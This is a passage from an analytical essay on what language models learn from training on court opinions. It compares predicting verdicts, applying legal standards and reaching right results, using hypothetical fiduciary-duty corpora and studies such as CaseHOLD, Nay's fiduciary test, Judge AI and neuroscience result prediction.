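Others have since taken up the broader idea under the name of legal alignment. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) sets out three research directions: making AI systems comply with the law, borrowing methods of legal interpretation, and using legal concepts as a blueprint for trust and cooperation. Borrowing methods of interpretation should depend less on correct verdicts than Nay's fiduciary example does, since a judge can read a statute carefully and still get the facts wrong. But the paper proposes research and doesn't establish what models learn from judicial opinions.

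### Three aims that need different data

Suppose a client sues her adviser over a hidden commission. A developer who trains a model on opinions in such cases might want it to do any of the following:

- predict the verdict that a court will give
- apply the standard to the facts as the court has them
- reach the right result, given what really happened and what the law should require

Applying a legal standard is different from predicting verdicts, though the two can look like the same task. Appeal courts reverse lower courts for misapplying the law, and supreme courts sometimes overrule their own decisions as mistaken. Those judgments make sense only if the standard is something other than the latest verdict. Nay, however, places his work in the tradition of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, whose theory treats a statement of the law as a forecast of what courts will do. Holmes wrote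 in 1897 that a duty to keep a contract means a prediction that you must pay damages if you break it, and nothing else.

Nay says that court opinions give legal standards an "objective" resolution, at least in theory. This gives a developer an official answer for every case, which is an advantage over opinion surveys. But the official answer may not follow from the standard.

A court can also apply the standard correctly and still reach the wrong result. If the adviser hid a commission but the client can't prove it, the court may correctly apply the law to the evidence and rule for the adviser. The opinion is still a good lesson in fiduciary duty, because its conclusion follows from the facts it states.

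An error in the corpus can therefore make a model worse for one purpose and better for another. The entries below are my predictions, not measurements, based on the earlier sections on independent and shared errors.

| Problem in the corpus | Predicting the verdict | Applying the standard | Reaching the right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts occasionally misapply the standard, in no pattern | Limits accuracy | Little harm with enough cases | Little harm with enough cases |
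| Courts often misapply it against one group | Helps, if courts keep doing so | Harms that group | Harms that group |
| Courts believe false evidence but reason correctly from it | Little harm | Little harm | Harm if the false evidence follows a pattern |
| The law has changed since the verdict | Harm, unless the model tracks dates | Harm, unless the model tracks dates | Harm, if the new law is better |
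| The law is unjust | Little harm | Little harm | Harm |

A firm that forecasts lawsuits should probably leave biased verdicts in its corpus, but they should be a serious concern for a firm that builds an AI adviser, even if both firms buy the same collection of opinions.

### One hundred missed breaches

A second invented corpus contains 1,000 cases in which an adviser broke his fiduciary duty and the evidence showed it. Courts find the breach in 900 cases and miss it in 100. Of the 1,000 claimants, 150 have no lawyer.

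If the errors are spread evenly, courts miss 85 breaches among the 850 claimants with lawyers and 15 among the 150 without, so the correct verdict has a 90% majority in both groups. But all 100 errors could fall on the claimants without lawyers, and courts would then get only 50 of those 150 cases right.

Suppose a model predicts this corpus perfectly, can tell from the facts who broke a duty and who had a lawyer, and always gives the most likely verdict.

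| | Errors fall evenly | Errors all fall on claimants without lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Courts right, claimant has a lawyer | 90% | 100% |
| Courts right, claimant has no lawyer | 90% | 33% |
| Model's verdict matches the court's | 90% | 95% |
| Model's verdict is correct | 100% | 85% |

The courts are right 90% of the time in both columns. The model finds every breach when the courts' errors are spread evenly. When the errors are concentrated among claimants without lawyers, it learns to predict that these claimants will lose and gets every one of their cases wrong, as with the careless local employers earlier. It becomes better at predicting judges but worse at applying the standard, so a developer who measured only how often it agreed with the courts would mistake this for an improvement.

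The model may still have learned the concept of fiduciary duty from the other 850 cases. To test this, a researcher could take a case where the model predicts that the claimant will lose, edit the text to give the claimant a lawyer, and leave the adviser's conduct unchanged. If the predicted verdict changes, the model had already detected the breach in the original version and had also learned that courts tend to overlook a breach when nobody argues it.

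The same kind of edit could improve the training data. Nay notes that language models often learn spurious associations, and cites work on adding copies of texts with the label changed and as little else as possible. Here a developer would want to change whether the claimant has a lawyer and keep the verdict. If she copied the 850 sound cases and removed the lawyer from each copy, the claimants without lawyers would have 900 correct verdicts and 100 wrong ones, which restores the 90% majority. She would need only 51 copies for a bare majority of correct verdicts.

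These numbers depend on knowing that every adviser had broken his duty. In a real corpus, the developer would see only that claimants without lawyers usually lose. Some of these claimants may have had weak claims, or good claims they couldn't prove by themselves. If so, her edited copies would teach the model something false. She would first need the blind check by lawyers described earlier.

### What a filter for chance would let through

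Nay proposes two questions for deciding which legal text to train on. One is whether the text would teach facts about the world or a legal skill. For example, a model could learn the fact that Americans drive on the right, or the skill of applying a driving statute to an unfamiliar situation.

Nay also distinguishes uncertainty that training could remove from uncertainty it could not. Uncertainty is epistemic when more data would bring a model closer to an answer, such as whether citizens would rather reduce the risk of climate change or protect endangered species. It is aleatory when the answer comes down to chance, as with a defendant's middle name or the weather on a day a year from now. He would apply as much data as possible to the epistemic kind and avoid trying to learn the aleatory kind. He warns that the two are rough abstractions on a continuum, and that telling them apart is a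 major hurdle and depends on context.

The filter makes sense for middle names, which are arbitrary facts like the birthdays discussed earlier. It helps much less with wrong verdicts, because it separates what a model can learn from what it can't, and a model can learn some errors very well.

In the breach example, when the courts' errors fall evenly, the opinions don't reveal which breaches the courts will miss, and Nay's filter would class that uncertainty as chance. But the developer can't remove the chance errors without losing evidence about the standard, because both come from the same verdicts. When the errors all fall on claimants without lawyers, much of the uncertainty is epistemic, because more data would show the pattern more clearly. A developer who followed the filter mechanically would then use as much data as she could to teach the model the courts' prejudice.

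Nay discusses this kind of bias, writing that many historical actions in legal data represent institutionalised prejudice and partisan politics, which makes the choice of data especially important. He mentions existing methods for making models fairer by changing the data, the training or the finished model's predictions. He also calls for research on how to weight legal data by how well it expresses people's current views, with allowance for historical injustice. I think weighting is more promising than the filter for wrong verdicts, but somebody has to judge which verdicts deserve less weight, and that judgement can't come from the corpus.

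### When one case outweighs four hundred

Most of the theory in earlier sections treats the most common answer as the best guide to the right one. Law often works differently, because some courts have authority over others. Suppose 400 opinions apply an old test for fiduciary duty. A supreme court then replaces it with a new test, which 20 later opinions apply. The new test is now the law, but only about 5% of the opinions use it. A model that can't tell when a case took place would nearly always apply the old test.

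Each of the 400 old opinions may have applied the law of its day correctly, and a model that keeps track of dates can learn both tests from the opinions. The harm comes from treating all 420 as answers to the same question.

According to Nay, one advantage of law over ethical theory is that governments formally revise laws as citizens' views change, so a model that learns from law could stay up to date. In later work, he suggests further training passes over the latest data. In this example, though, a developer who relied on repetition would have to show the model each new opinion more than 20 times to outnumber the old ones. It would be simpler to put the date and court at the top of every opinion and add a note to any case that a later court has overruled.

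Recent models still have trouble with overruling. In *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested several on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. The models did worse on historical cases than on modern ones and tended to rely on shallow reasoning. In open-ended tasks, they sometimes named overrulings that were impossible given the dates, although they handled dates well enough in simpler questions.

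That pattern resembles the failures to use a concept described in an earlier section, since the models evidently had some grasp of the order of events but failed to use it in harder tasks. The study mainly tested how well models understand long legal documents, so we can't learn from it how pre-training had separated current law from old law. It does suggest that a developer shouldn't count on a model to separate them without help.

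### What legal pre-training has taught models

The clearest early evidence comes from *When Does Pretraining Help?* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2021), which introduced CaseHOLD, a set of more than 53,000 multiple-choice questions about legal holdings. A holding is the point of law that a case decided, and judges often summarize it briefly when they cite the case. The researchers removed that summary and had a model pick the right one from five options.

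The models were versions of BERT, an older kind of language model that learns to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. A version trained on about 3.5 million US court decisions, with a vocabulary made for legal text, scored about 7 points higher out of 100 than a version with comparable extra training on general text. The gains were smaller for spotting sentences that overrule an earlier case, which ordinary BERT already did well, and for finding potentially unfair clauses in online terms of service, which look less like court opinions. Legal pre-training therefore helped most when the task was difficult and similar to the training text.

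Nay similarly reports that legal training had produced slightly better performance in the limited work done by then. CaseHOLD compares models with and without legal training, which is necessary to credit the training for any improvement. But a model can match a citation to its holding without assessing whether the earlier court was right or being able to apply the holding to a new dispute. By the four tests in the first section, this is evidence of better prediction.

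Another experiment concerned a convention that courts follow when they let someone sue under a false name such as Jane Doe. Henderson and colleagues (2022) trained a version of BERT on Pile of Law, their 256-gigabyte collection of legal text. In a passage that Nay quotes, they report that in cases that actually used pseudonyms, their model ranked "Jane Doe" about 3 points higher than a standard BERT did. Their model also favoured the name slightly more in general, but the advantage remained after they adjusted for that.

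A model can pick up a legal norm from how courts behave, without anyone labelling examples of it. But this norm is easy to learn that way, because it consists mostly of what courts usually do. A harder test would use cases in which a court should have protected someone's name and didn't. A model should suggest a pseudonym in those cases only if it has learned the reasons for using one, such as privacy, and not just the courts' habits.

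### Nay's test of fiduciary duty

*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) tested whether general-purpose models understood fiduciary duty, Nay's main example. He started with more than 18,000 US court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty, and kept the 1,000 that discussed it most. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, then its newest model, broke each opinion into steps that gave the situation, what somebody did, and whether the court viewed the action positively, negatively or neither way. The model also removed opinions it classified as unsuitable, which left just over 500, with a median of seven steps each.

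He then showed three models the situation and the action and asked them for the court's view, using only steps where that view was positive or negative. A program that always gave the same answer would have been right about half the time.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy when the model's stated confidence was above 50 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| curie (2020) | 27% | Gave no confidence scores |
| text-davinci-002 | 73% | 76% |
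| text-davinci-003 | 78% | 81% |

Nay takes this to suggest that models will understand legal standards better as they improve in general. That may be right, but the three models differed in several ways, including size and post-training, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from pre-training, let alone from pre-training on law. Isolating the effect of training on court opinions would take a controlled comparison like the one with CaseHOLD.

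Even the oldest model's low score, 27%, is weak evidence of what it had learned about fiduciaries. The models could answer "unsure", which was never correct on the steps in the test, so a model choosing among the three answers at random would have scored 33%. The oldest model also gave no confidence scores when asked for them, so it may have been bad at following the instructions.

The high scores may be inflated because the descriptions gave away some answers. The model that wrote them had read the court's opinion. In Nay's published example, about a bank's retirement plan, one action reads "M&T Bank failed to monitor the Plan's investments", and the court's view is negative. A reader who knew nothing about fiduciary duty could guess that from "failed". Several steps in the example also describe what the plaintiffs alleged, so their labels may reflect one side's accusations. The model that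 scored 78% also wrote the descriptions, which could have helped it further.

Nay called the results provisional, and paralegals were still checking the labels. He also described the test as only a first step towards measuring whether a model had fully learned what it means to be a fiduciary.

Even a perfect version of the test would measure only how well a model predicts court rulings. In the breach example, with all the errors made against claimants without lawyers, a model that applied the standard perfectly would agree with the courts 90% of the time, while one that had learned their prejudice would agree 95% of the time. To tell these models apart, a researcher could use rulings that a higher court later reversed for misapplying the standard, and see which court each model agreed with. Nay's models are also long out of date, so finding out what current models have learned would require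 a new test.

### A model that followed precedent when judges didn't

An experiment from 2025 does distinguish following the law from deciding as judges do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Sympathy affected the judges' decisions, but precedent did not. The opposite was true of GPT-4o, and of law students in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, but none worked.

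GPT-4o did not respond to sympathy, which suggests that pre-training does not simply teach models to reproduce judges' verdicts, biases included. This may be because judges write their opinions in terms of precedent and rarely admit to sympathy, so a model that learns from the opinions would learn the official reasons better than the real ones. That would help a developer who wants a model to apply the standard, but it would make the model less useful for forecasting verdicts.

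However, the experiment used only one invented case and a model that had been through post-training, which may have taught it to reason like a careful student. The experiment also doesn't rule out the pattern in the breach example. A judge may never give the claimant's lack of a lawyer as a reason for ruling against her, but the opinion will usually reveal it somewhere, and a model can learn from that.

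### Predicting results in neuroscience

Scientific papers are another kind of text whose conclusions are sometimes wrong. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo, Rechardt and colleagues had models and neuroscientists choose between two versions of a recent study's summary, one with the real result and one with an altered result that still made sense. A model's choice was the version whose wording it predicted better. The models picked the real version 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the experts. Fine-tuning a model on neuroscience papers improved its accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

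The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they were using the background and methods to judge which result was likelier. The researchers also looked for signs that the models had memorised the summaries and found none.

These predictions are impressive, but the test counted whatever the paper reported as correct, so a model that correctly doubted a false finding would lose a point. If neuroscientists tend to publish results that fit a popular theory, a model could also score well by learning which theories are popular.

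Two follow-ups make it harder to say what the models had learned. In one, Luo and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on neuroscience text alone, and it matched the experts. In the other, models they trained on backwards scientific text did as well as models trained on normal text. The results suggest that the useful patterns are in the neuroscience literature itself and that a model doesn't need to process it the way a person does. They don't show whether those patterns amount to concepts about the brain.

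Scientists can repeat an experiment, so a researcher could collect studies that later teams repeated with a different result, train a model only on papers from before the repeats, and test whether it favours the original finding or the later one. Nobody can rerun a lawsuit in the same way, so the nearest legal equivalent is an appeal.
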